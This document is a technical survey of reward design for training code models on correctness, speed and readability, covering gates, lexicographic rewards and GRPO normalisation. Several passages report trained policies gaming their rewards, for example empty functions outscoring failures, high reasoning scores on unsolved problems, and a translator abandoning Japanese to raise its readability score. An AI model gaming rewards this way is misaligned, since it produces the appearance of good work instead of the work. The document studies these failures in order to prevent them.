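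DPO alone reached 83.01% on correctness and 82.58 on efficiency, while RLOO alone reached 86.19% and 78.99. Adding the second stage to DPO raised correctness by 4.5 points but efficiency by only 1.4, although that stage was meant to make the code faster. A gated reward can thus improve correctness considerably, since most of the reward comes from passing the tests.

### Gating a learned score

Gates are also useful for scores from learned reward models, which a policy can exploit more easily than tests. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, applied one to the reasoning that a model writes before its code. (An earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior-GRPO.) They took examples of reasoning, had a language model write improved and deliberately damaged versions, and trained a reward model to tell the better version from the worse. Its score lies between 0 and 1 and enters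 the reward as

R = format + c + c·(reasoning score)

The format term is 1 if the response has the required layout. For responses that do, the reward is a hard gate with λ = 1, plus a constant.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, with and without the gated reasoning score. The model averaged 50.4% across several coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on format and correctness alone, and 58.5% after training with the reasoning score added. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored 30.7%, 32.5% and 36.1% in the same three conditions on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems.

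Two looser designs did worse than the hard gate over the first 500 training steps. One multiplied the reasoning score by the pass rate, so a program that passed half its tests got half its reasoning score. The other, which did worst, added the reasoning score to every program's reward. With addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps, but the model didn't get better at solving problems. With the gate, the score rose slowly and the model improved.

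With plain addition, a likely cause of this failure is the groups in which every program fails. The reasoning score alone then determines which programs the update reinforces, so the model can learn to earn high reasoning scores on problems it can't solve. The hard gate gives no reward for that. Inversions, in which a wrong program outscores a correct one, can't explain the failure, because a wrong program with perfect reasoning earns 1 plus the format term, which only ties with a correct program whose reasoning scores 0.

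With the hard gate, the model can also learn from a group in which every program passes. If correctness were the whole reward, a group containing only A, B and E would have no effect, because all three would earn 1. Under the hard gate they earn 1.48, 1.66 and 1.50, so their advantages are −0.07, +0.11 and −0.05.

ReCode's improvement in correctness may not carry over when the secondary score measures efficiency or readability. ReCode's secondary score rewards sound reasoning, which helps a model write working code, so raising that score tends to raise correctness too. But faster code can require a harder algorithm, and clear names don't make a program pass more tests.

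Masud and colleagues recommend this approach in general. They advise using learned preference scores only for secondary goals and, where possible, applying them only after the code passes its tests. They warn against weighted sums that let such scores make up for failed tests. They also suggest tracking correctness separately during training to detect when the reward rises but correctness doesn't. Their main example of conditioning a preference score on test results is Posterior-GRPO, so their recommendation is not independent evidence that ReCode's gate works.

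### A smooth gate outside coding

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the most detailed account of replacing a summed reward with a smooth gate. It covers Verma's own training runs on a 4-billion-parameter search agent, a model that answers questions by looking up documents, rather than on a code model. The original reward added a correctness score to a bonus for basing the answer on the retrieved text, and subtracted penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed requests. The correctness score was F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the expected one.

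By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training broke down around step 1,302. Doubling the maximum answer length didn't help, so Verma blamed the form of the reward. He then multiplied all the secondary terms by F1·σ(F1), the gate function used for the five programs, and reports that the problem stopped.

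The evidence that adding the gate fixed the problem is limited. In a later comparison, a run without the gate did worse than the gated version but didn't break down. Verma also evaluated the best gated model twice on 500 questions from each dataset and got averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. He hasn't resolved this 7.7-point gap, which is larger than the fall in accuracy that led him to add the gate.

Verma prefers a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, so it has no sudden jumps. GRPO doesn't need this, because it uses only the reward's value, not its slope. In practice, a smooth gate helps because partly correct answers can still earn some secondary credit, which is useful when few answers are fully correct. In coding, however, that credit also lets program C outrank B.

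His gate multiplies the penalties as well as the bonus, so a completely wrong answer loses no extra points however many searches the model made. If a coding reward multiplied its penalties for slow or untidy code by the same kind of gate, it would never penalise these faults in a failing program.

### When every program fails

The main drawback of a hard gate is that a group in which every program fails gives no learning signal, which is true of any pass-or-fail reward. If each program passes independently with probability p, all 16 programs in a group fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 19% when p is 10%, 44% when p is 5%, and 85% when p is 1%.

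A collapsed reward makes groups with no signal much more common because a program has to be fast as well as correct to earn anything. Suppose 20% of programs are correct, and a tenth of those are fast enough. With a hard gate, all 16 programs would earn 0 in only 3% of groups. With the collapsed reward, only 2% of programs earn anything, so all 16 would earn 0 in 72% of groups. A two-gate reward avoids this increase because correct but slow programs still earn more than wrong ones.

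When nearly every answer fails, Verma recommends starting with easier problems and gradually increasing the difficulty, or improving the model first by training it on good examples. The DPO stage that Feng and colleagues used has a similar effect.

The training examples need to be chosen carefully, though. When Feng and colleagues trained a model on the fastest correct solution it had found for each problem, its correctness on Mercury rose from 77.20% to 83.20%, but its efficiency score fell from 74.80 to 66.36. They think efficiency fell because the model's few correct solutions to hard problems were often slow brute-force programs. On easy problems, once every program passes, only the secondary scores distinguish them, so further training rewards speed or style alone.

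Another remedy is to give partial credit to programs that fail the gate. Such a program could earn 0.5q, where q is its pass rate, while a correct one still earns 1 + λs. C would then earn 0.45 and D would earn 0, and no incorrect program could outrank a correct one.

But partial credit raises the reward for failing code, so it weakens the bound on lost correctness. Suppose λ = 1, and compare a slow method that always works with a very fast one that passes 90% of the tests when it fails. The slow method always gets a reward of 1. Without partial credit, the fast method must work more than 50% of the time to get a higher average reward. With partial credit, it gets 2 when it works and 0.45 when it fails, so it needs to work only about 35% of the time. Penalties for failure, such as those in ACECode, have the opposite effect.

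Partial credit may also bring little benefit. Li and colleagues found that a plain pass-rate reward gave no lasting gain. They also tried using it only at the start, when full passes are rare, and switched to a pass-or-fail reward after 256 of 768 steps. The final model did no better than one trained on the pass-or-fail reward throughout. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, had more success with a different weighting. They found that most tests are easy. On 53% of the problems in a large training set, more than 90% of the tests were each passed by over 80% of the programs from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. A plain pass rate therefore mostly rewards a model for passing tests it already usually passes.

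Their method, VeRPO, recalculates the test weights for each group of programs. A test gets less weight if many programs pass it or if many other tests have a similar pass rate. VeRPO adds this partial credit to a separate reward for passing every test. When the model has one attempt at each problem, the partial credit can't cause an inversion, because a correct program receives credit for every test. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 8.83 percentage points over other rewards. The method has no efficiency or readability term, so the result shows only that carefully weighted partial credit can help with correctness.

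A simpler option is to grade failures by type. Fan and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for passing, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. After 400 steps, ReCode combined with these grades solved 27.1% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 25.3% for ReCode alone. The percentages imply a test set of 166 problems, so the difference is three problems. An empty function also gets −0.3, the highest grade for a failure, because it compiles and doesn't crash. If every other program in the group crashes or doesn't compile, the update reinforces the empty function most strongly.

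## Can a reward rank correctness first, then speed, then readability?

A gated reward protects correctness, but it usually still adds efficiency and readability together, so the designer has to decide how much speed a clearer program is worth. A lexicographic ordering removes that decision by using each later criterion only to break ties on the earlier ones. Extra speed therefore can't make up for a failed test, nor can better readability make up for lost speed.

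Programs A, B and E are all correct, so they tie on the first criterion. Their efficiency scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 put them in the order B, E, A. The wrong programs come last, but their order depends on how the designer measures correctness. Under strict correctness, C and D tie at 0, and the empty function D ranks above C because it is faster. With the pass rate, C's 0.9 puts it above D.

The pass rate is safer in this ranking than in a weighted sum or a smooth gate, because a program that fails a test, such as C, ranks below every correct program however fast and readable it is.

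Readability doesn't affect this ranking, and it wouldn't affect the ranking in almost any other group, because two measured running times are almost never identical. A correct program with an efficiency of 0.901 ranks above one with 0.900, even if its code is unreadable and the difference is only timing noise.

### Creating ties with buckets

Readability matters only if programs tie on speed. One way to create ties is to group the efficiency scores into a few buckets. If every program with an efficiency of at least 0.5 counts as fast, B and E tie, and E wins because it is more readable (0.5 against 0.3).

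| Criteria, in order | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Strict correctness, efficiency, readability | B, E, A, D, C |
| Pass rate, efficiency, readability | B, E, A, C, D |
| Pass rate, fast or slow, readability | E, B, A, C, D |

The bucket edges then matter a great deal. If noise lowered E's measured efficiency from 0.50 to 0.49, E would join A in the slow bucket, lose to it on readability, and drop from first to third. Narrower buckets would let finer differences in speed count but leave fewer ties for readability to settle.

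The two-gate reward ranks programs lexicographically, first by correctness and then by which of two speed buckets they fall into. It does not include readability. Chambon and colleagues also built a graded version, in which a correct program's reward rises continuously with its speed.

### Turning the order into a number

GRPO needs numbers, and a finite set of levels is easy to number. Suppose correctness c is 0 or 1, speed v is 0 for slow and 1 for fast, and readability u is 0 below 0.4, 1 from 0.4 up to 0.7, and 2 from there upwards. The reward

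R = 6c + 3v + u

then reproduces the order. Being fast is worth 3, more than the 2 points that readability can add. Being correct is worth 6, more than the 5 points that speed and readability can add together. E gets 10, B gets 9, A gets 8, and C and D get 5 each. In general, with m speed levels and n readability levels, one step of readability is worth 1, one step of speed is worth n, and correctness is worth m × n.

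This reward is a weighted sum of bucketed scores, with weights large enough that a lower-ranked criterion never outweighs a higher-ranked one. It keeps the weighted sum's incentive to give up on hard problems, because the empty function always earns 5. Multiplying the whole reward by c removes that incentive.

The score ranges for different priority levels must not overlap, or an answer that does worse on the top priority can still get the higher score. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas, using a reward it calls lexicographic. The reward checks each idea against five primary and four secondary requirements. An idea that meets at least four primary requirements earns one point for each primary requirement it meets, and any other idea earns one point for each requirement it meets of either kind. An idea that meets all five primary requirements therefore gets 5, while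 one that meets three primary and all four secondary requirements gets 7.

No single reward can rank programs by correctness, then speed, then readability if speed and readability have continuous scores. This is a classic result in economics, associated with Gérard Debreu. Suppose a reward did rank correct programs by speed and then by readability. At each speed, the most readable program would get a higher reward than the least readable one, so the rewards at that speed would span an interval. The intervals for different speeds could not overlap, because every faster program must get a higher reward than every slower one. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction, such as 3/7, that no other interval contains. But speed scores can take any real value between 0 and 1, and there are more of those values than there are fractions, so the speeds cannot each have their own fraction.

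Rounding speed avoids the problem in principle, but readability still has little effect on the reward. With speed rounded to three decimal places, the whole range of readability has to fit within a thousandth of the range of speed.

Another way to avoid the problem is to rank the answers within each group, since any finite group can be sorted. *GOPO* (2026) replaces rewards with evenly spaced advantages, from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. However, if every program in a group failed, the best of them would still get +2, the same as a fast, correct program that ranked first in its group. *GOPO* proposes the method for tasks whose answers a program can't check, which have no clear line between right and wrong anyway.

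### Keeping the order during the update

Other methods keep separate advantages for the main score and the secondary score and limit what the secondary one can do. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, propose a rule called PAPO. If both advantages have the same sign, PAPO adds them. If they conflict, the secondary advantage can shrink the main one towards zero but can't reverse it:

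A = A_main × [1 − tanh(α|A_sec|/|A_main|)]

Here α is the weight of the secondary advantage, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Suppose a wrong program has a main advantage of −0.5 and a secondary advantage of +2, and α is 1. Adding the two advantages gives +1.5, which reinforces the wrong program. PAPO gives about −0.0003, so the update hardly discourages the program.

With strict correctness, PAPO never ranks a wrong program above a correct one in the same group. With a pass rate instead, it guarantees only that programs above the average pass rate rank above those below it. The five programs have an average pass rate of 0.78, so B and C are both above average. With α = 1 and the secondary score s = 0.6e + 0.4r, C gets the highest advantage.

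*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) enforces the order between every pair of programs. It adjusts the secondary scores as little as possible until no program with a higher main score has a lower secondary score. If program B has a higher pass rate than program C but a lower secondary score, the adjustment makes their secondary scores equal, and B ranks higher because of its pass rate.

Leng and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. For code, the main score was the pass rate and the secondary score rewarded short responses. Averaged over the four kinds of task, both versions of CONCUR did better than seven other methods and better than training without the secondary rewards. But the default version gives equal secondary scores to all programs that pass every test. That suits a designer who wants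 to stop brevity from harming correctness, but it would not reward the fast program B more than the slow program A.

### RLPF, a reward with ordered levels

*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026), short for reinforcement learning from performance feedback, uses a fixed reward scale that puts correctness first and speed second and leaves out readability. Each training task includes a working but slow baseline program and a faster one by a human expert. The reward depends on how far up the scale the model's program gets.

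| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No program in the response | −0.05 |
| Program doesn't compile | 0.00 |
| Program doesn't run successfully | 0.05 |
| Program runs but gives wrong output | 0.10 |
| Correct, no faster than the baseline | 0.15 |
| Correct, faster than the baseline but slower than the expert | Between 0.16 and 1.16 |
| Correct, at least as fast as the expert | 1.26 |

For correct programs, the main term is the share of the runtime gap between baseline and expert that the program closes. A program that beats the baseline gets another 0.16, and one that matches the expert gets a further 0.10. If the baseline takes ten seconds and the expert's program takes two, a six-second program closes half the gap and gets 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66.

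Suppose A is the baseline, B is the expert's program, and E closes half the gap between them. B earns 1.26, E earns 0.66, A earns 0.15, and C and D earn 0.10 each. These rewards are in the right order but very unevenly spaced. The group's average is 0.454, so A has an advantage of −0.304 and the empty function has −0.354, which means the update discourages a slow correct program almost as strongly as an empty one.

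Jing and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-32B using GRPO with eight programs per problem. They took the tasks from PerfCodeBench, their collection of 1,854 speed problems in C, C++, CUDA, Go, Java and Python. They trained on 1,413 tasks and tested on 306 from different problem families. The share of correct programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6%. Relative efficiency, the average share of the gap closed with failures counted as zero, rose from 8.1% to 38.6%.

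They also trained the same model with simpler rewards and with parts of the RLPF reward removed. In another run, they used GPT-5.4's correct programs as the speed target where available, and the expert's otherwise.

| Training reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | Matches expert | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
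| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.6% | 24.7% |
| RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% | 38.6% |
| RLPF with GPT-5.4 targets | 50.3% | 42.8% | 25.5% | 36.5% |
| RLPF without the 0.16 bonus | 40.5% | 32.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| RLPF without the 0.10 bonus | 39.9% | 31.0% | 19.6% | 25.1% |
| RLPF without failure levels | 39.5% | 31.0% | 19.0% | 24.2% |

Most of the rise in relative efficiency over the original model comes from writing more correct programs. The average gap closed by correct programs, calculated by dividing relative efficiency by the share of programs that were correct, was 73% before training and 71% after. The trained model probably solved harder tasks too, so it may still have learned something about speed.

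Correctness-only training is a more informative comparison. Its correct programs closed only 58% of the gap on average, and 37% were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15% for RLPF. The speed reward therefore seems to have changed which correct programs the model wrote.

It may also have improved correctness, but this is less clear. The RLPF model solved 34 tasks that the correctness-only model failed, but failed 20 that the other model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

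The runs with parts of the reward removed are hard to interpret. Removing the 0.10 bonus lowered correctness by almost 15 points, although only programs that are correct and as fast as the expert's can receive it. Removing either of the other parts had nearly the same effect, and all three versions scored well below correctness-only training. Chance differences between runs could explain much of this, because each reward had only one run, which took around 70 hours on eight GPUs. Jing and colleagues say that the results can't establish whether every part is necessary.

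The failure levels have a plausible purpose. If the original model writes a correct program 11% of the time, all eight programs fail in at least 39% of groups, and the levels still give those groups a learning signal. The evidence for a benefit is mixed, however. By one of the paper's counts, 90 of the RLPF model's test programs failed to compile or run, compared with 60 for the correctness-only model. (Another count puts the RLPF figure at 139.)

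The gains carried over only slightly to EffiBench-X, a different set of problems. Correctness changed little there, and on problems that the models solved both before and after training, RLPF's programs were 3.9% faster on average.

### Why ordered programs don't give ordered policies

RLPF always ranks a correct program above a wrong one. Like a hard gate, though, it can still favour a policy that is correct less often but produces faster programs.

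Suppose the model can either write a slow program that always works, for 0.15, or attempt an expert-level program. The attempt earns 1.26 with probability q and otherwise gives wrong output, for 0.10. It has the higher average reward if

1.26q + 0.10(1 − q) > 0.15

which holds when q is above about 4.3%. The reward therefore favours a method that works one time in 20 over a method that never fails. This goes further than the λ/(1 + λ) bound for a hard gate with the same rewards for correct programs, because wrong output also earns something.

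On nearly every PerfCodeBench task, a model can make such a safe choice by returning the baseline's code unchanged. The prompt includes that code, which should pass the tests unless it is longer than the 768 tokens allowed for a response. A model that always copied the baseline would be correct far more often than any model in the table, but it would earn only about 0.15 per task.

The designer can raise the threshold without changing the order of the programs. For example, adding 10 to the reward of every correct program raises the required q from 4.3% to 90%, so the numbers given to the levels matter as much as their order. But no finite numbers make correctness an absolute priority, because a fast method that is reliable enough will always have a higher expected reward than a slow one that never fails.

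Although RLPF's reward allows a loss of correctness, its model was correct on 54.6% of tasks, compared with 50.0% after correctness-only training. One possible reason is that the original model failed on almost nine tasks in ten, so it had few slow but reliable solutions to lose and could gain much more reward by learning to write working code. The risk of losing correctness would be greater for a model that already solves most of its training problems.

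The problem isn't specific to RLPF. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace it to continuity, an assumption behind averaging. Continuity means that, given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad one is exactly as desirable as the middling one. For RLPF, that gamble is the 4.3% chance of an expert-level program. An absolute priority for correctness allows no such gamble. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences which break continuity but meet the other standard conditions need a list of numbers, compared lexicographically, instead of a single number.

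Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a related result for reinforcement learning in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. No single reward can rank all policies by one score and then by another, except in special cases such as when the two scores always agree. A single reward can still make one chosen policy the best if that policy's choices aren't random. But they point out that training rarely reaches the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. In the correctness-only run, for example, copying the baseline would have earned close to the maximum reward, yet the trained model was correct on only half of the tasks.

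### Ordering policies directly

A lexicographic ordering ranks policies first by how often they write correct programs, then by speed. Applied strictly, it has the same defect as an ordering of programs by raw efficiency. A policy that is correct 90.01% of the time ranks above one that is correct 90% of the time, even if the second writes code that runs ten times as fast. Two policies almost never tie exactly on correctness, so speed would hardly ever matter.

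A threshold creates ties. If 90% correct is enough, policies that are correct 91% and 95% of the time tie, and the faster one wins. A policy at 89% loses to both, whatever its speed. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, gave early algorithms for learning with several criteria in a fixed order, and *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) links their work to the idea of setting a minimum value for a criterion. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the few earlier methods for such tasks had no guarantees and sometimes failed even to reach the goal.

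The method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) first maximises the main score, then maximises the second score while keeping the main score within a small tolerance of the best result achieved so far. For code, the first stage might reach 92% correct, and with a tolerance of one point the second stage would look for the fastest policy that stays above 91%. The designer doesn't need to know in advance what correctness rate the model can reach. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their algorithms converge to policies that satisfy this order of priorities.

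Skalse and colleagues tested the method on small control problems. In one, an agent drove a car through a busy junction. Its first goal was to avoid collisions and its second was to reach its destination. Every method tested, including theirs, had about as many collisions as a random driver but still got better at reaching the destination. They count this as failing gracefully, but the same behavior could be harmful in coding. If the model can't learn to solve the problems, the second stage would reward speed alone and lead to empty functions, unless wrong programs get no credit for speed.

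Constrained reinforcement learning sets the required level of correctness in advance. For example, the designer could ask for the highest average speed score, counting wrong programs as 0, among policies that are correct at least 85% of the time. Training then uses the reward

R = c·s + μ·c

where s is the speed score and μ (mu) is the current value of being correct. As *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, such a multiplier rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls once the policy meets it.

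In the earlier example, a hard gate with λ = 1 gave a higher average reward to a policy that is correct 70% of the time than to one that is correct 90% of the time but writes slower code. The constraint rules out the less accurate policy. If training moved towards that policy, the multiplier μ would rise, and once μ passed 2.25 the more accurate policy would have the higher average reward. This is the same as lowering λ below 0.44, so updating μ automatically has the effect of tuning λ, which the designer of a gate has to choose. Like the bound for a gate, the constraint applies only to the average over all problems.

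No published work appears to train a code model for speed while treating correctness as a constraint on the policy or as the first priority in ranking policies. The closest is *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026), which applies constrained reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Its model can ask questions before it writes a program. The constraints limit the number of questions and turns, with no separate constraint on correctness or speed.

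Outside coding, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains one language model from several specialist models, ranking correct answers first, sound reasoning second and brevity third. For each answer, the method picks the specialist for the highest-ranked goal that the answer doesn't meet, and removes any part of that specialist's correction that works against a higher-ranked specialist. With four specialists, the trained model kept about 90% of their gains in accuracy and reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method.

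## Does a small weight stay small after rewards are normalised?

It often doesn't. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards in the group, and this can make a one per cent bonus count as much as passing the tests. The advantage of program i is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is the program's reward and std(R) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, roughly their typical distance from the mean.

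Suppose the model writes eight correct programs and the reward is 1 + 0.01·r, where r is 1 for readable code and 0 otherwise. Four programs are readable and earn 1.01, and the other four earn 1.00. The mean is 1.005 and every reward is 0.005 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.005. The readable programs get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

Now suppose four programs pass the tests and four fail, with no difference in readability. The rewards are 1 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. The update therefore pushes as hard for readability in the first group as for working code in the second. Cutting the bonus from 0.01 to 0.001 wouldn't help, because the top and bottom of the fraction shrink together. (Implementations that compute the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n get ±0.94 in both groups.)

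The bonus stays small when some programs fail. If six of the eight pass and three of those are readable, the readable ones get +0.59, the other correct ones +0.57 and the wrong ones −1.73. Readability then adds about 0.02, compared with 2 when every program passes.

Groups in which every program passes become more common as the model improves. If each program passes independently with the same probability, all eight pass in 0.4% of groups when that probability is 50%, in 17% when it is 80%, and in 43% when it is 90%.

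### Gates and orderings after division

Dividing by a positive number never changes the ranking within a group, so a reward that prevents inversions still prevents them. But it does change the sizes of the differences between rewards. As *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) points out, a designer can know that a small bonus preserves the order of rewards without knowing how much it influences the update.

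Suppose the reward is the hard gate, R = c(1 + λs), and a group contains only the correct programs A, B and E. With λ = 0.05 and no division by the group's standard deviation, no advantage is larger than 0.006. With the division, A gets −0.83, B gets +1.41 and E gets −0.58 for any positive λ, so the update strongly discourages A even though A is correct.

A lexicographic reward has the same problem. Under R = 6c + 3v + u, E scores 10 and B scores 9 because E is one step more readable. In a group of only those two, normalisation gives E +1 and B −1, the same values as if B had failed the tests.

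The division also weakens the limit that λ sets on how much correctness can be lost for readability. With λ = 0.01, a perfectly readable method must work more than 99% of the time to earn a higher average reward, before normalisation, than an unreadable one that always works. Suppose four programs in each group of eight use the readable method and four use the unreadable one. When all eight pass, each readable program gets a normalised reward of +1. When one readable program fails, the four readable programs average only −0.37. Averaged over all outcomes, the update favours the readable method once it works about 75% of the time, rather than 99%.

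Groups in which every program fails have no effect under a hard gate, but under a weighted sum, dividing by the group's standard deviation can make them harmful. This can happen even with the earlier weights of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, which rule out inversions. If seven failed attempts score 0.5 on efficiency and readability, and the eighth program is an empty function that scores higher, the empty function gets an advantage of +2.65. The only correct program in a group of eight would get the same advantage under a pass-or-fail reward.

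Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this kind of failure in agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents earned a large reward for completing the task and a small one for predicting what they would observe next. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 for the prediction reward. In all three runs, the advantages grew to a similar size, and the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed at most 1% of tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to its level without the prediction reward. The same arithmetic applies to any small reward that failed attempts can earn, although these were not coding tasks.

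### Subtracting the mean without dividing

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing, as in the earlier examples. The eight correct programs then get ±0.005, while the group with four passes and four failures gets ±0.5, so the bonus again has one hundredth of the effect of correctness. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this change in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, as part of a method called Dr. GRPO, because they were concerned that the division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. They tested the method on mathematics with a single reward, so their results don't show what happens to secondary scores.

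Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also limits the effect of noise. If eight correct programs run equally fast but measurement error makes one look slightly faster, the division gives that program a normalised reward of +2.65. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the lower bound on the noise in such an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation makes the bound four times as large. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, but made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise. For their timing rewards, Chambon and colleagues also subtract the mean without dividing.

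The disadvantage is that the model may barely learn a secondary goal whose effect on the update is now small. *GDPO*, from researchers at Nvidia, tested this on tool calling, in which a model writes requests to other software. The reward added a correctness score between −3 and 3 to a format score of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the correct format 76% of the time after ordinary GRPO but 0% without the division. Its accuracy was similar, at 30.2% and 29.3%. The paper attributes the failure to unstable training, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

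Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which contains many groups. If that standard deviation is 0.4, the eight correct programs get normalised rewards of ±0.0125, and the programs in the group with four failures get ±1.25. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, shows that each group's influence then depends on how much its rewards vary.

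### Normalising each score separately

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't help when the scores have very different spreads. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the score with the larger spread dominates the sum. If two unrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the GRPO advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first score has little effect on the update.

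Their method, MO-GRPO, calculates an advantage for each score and adds the results:

A_i = (c_i − mean(c))/std(c) + (e_i − mean(e))/std(e) + (r_i − mean(r))/std(r)

Each of two unrelated scores then has a correlation of 0.71 with the total, whatever its original spread.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation but not on code, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they trained a Llama model to translate English into Japanese with GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model raised its readability score by not writing in Japanese at all. With MO-GRPO, readability rose to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. In comparisons scored by a model judge, the MO-GRPO translations beat the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO and 43% for Dr. GRPO.

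GDPO also normalises each score separately, but it can multiply the resulting advantages by weights before adding them. These weights still have an effect because they are applied after normalisation, whereas MO-GRPO cancels any weight applied to a score beforehand. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, which keeps their relative sizes. The table compares the methods on the two groups of eight programs, before this final rescaling.

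| Method | All correct, half readable | Half correct, equally readable |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a 0.01 bonus | ±1 | ±1 |
| Mean subtracted, no division | ±0.005 | ±0.5 |
| Separate normalisation, no weights | ±1 | ±1 |
| Separate normalisation, then a weight of 0.01 on readability | ±0.01 | ±1 |

### How separate normalisation can reward wrong code

Normalising each score separately gives them all the same spread, even if the differences are only noise. Suppose six of eight programs are correct. Seven of the eight have an efficiency of 0.500, and one wrong program has 0.501. Adding correctness and efficiency without normalising gives that program 0.501 and each correct program 1.5. After separate normalisation, the wrong program gets −1.73 for correctness and +2.65 for efficiency, a total of +0.91. Each correct program gets +0.58 and −0.38, a total of +0.20, so an efficiency difference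 of 0.001 has moved the wrong program above the correct ones.

Suitable weights can prevent this. Under strict correctness, the normalised correctness scores of a right and a wrong program differ by at least 2, because the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 score is at most 0.5. In a group of G programs, any other normalised score can differ by at most √(2G) between two programs. No inversion is possible if

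w_e + w_r < w_c·√(2/G)

With a correctness weight of 1, the efficiency and readability weights must therefore total less than 0.5 for groups of 8 and less than 0.35 for groups of 16. Even then, an empty function can get a positive advantage in a group where every solution fails.

Weights also don't always have the expected effect in training. *GDPO* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another, much easier to learn, for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward changed the share of overlong responses on American Invitational Mathematics Examination problems by less than two percentage points under both GRPO and GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed the model's behaviour.

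Overlapping rewards also complicate normalisation. *CorrGRPO* trains code models with separate rewards for valid syntax, successful compilation, running without errors and passing every test. A program with a syntax error loses all four, so normalising them separately in effect counts the same fault several times. The method adjusts for correlations between the rewards, and the paper reports better correctness at every model size. Its 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of problems on the first attempt.

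### Conditioning one score on another

Another remedy is to make the secondary score depend on the main one, as a correctness gate does. If the gated score can't be negative, a wrong program never scores higher on it than a correct one, so normalising the scores separately can't create inversions under strict correctness.

In the mathematics experiment, *GDPO* conditioned the length reward on a correct answer. Conditioning raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. The original model had scored 55.4%, so only GDPO with conditioning improved on it. Conditioning also raised the share of overlong responses, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO, though both remained below the original model's 85.6%. With conditioning, changing the weight of the length reward had a more predictable effect.

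The paper also tested GRPO and GDPO on code. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems. The rewards were the pass rate and a length reward, which the model received only if every test passed. A second pair of runs added a reward for code that compiles and runs without errors, even if its output is wrong. The figures are averages over four sets of test problems.

| Training | Tests passed | Responses over the length limit | Programs with errors |
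|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO passed 2.5 percentage points more tests than GRPO. With three, the two methods passed almost the same share, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer errors. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's share of tests passed by 1.4 points, perhaps because wrong programs can earn that reward just by running. None of the rewards measured how fast or readable the code was.

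Conditioning the secondary score on correctness doesn't solve the original problem when every program in a group passes, because they all qualify for the score. To keep the score's influence small, the designer must also avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation or apply the weight after that division.

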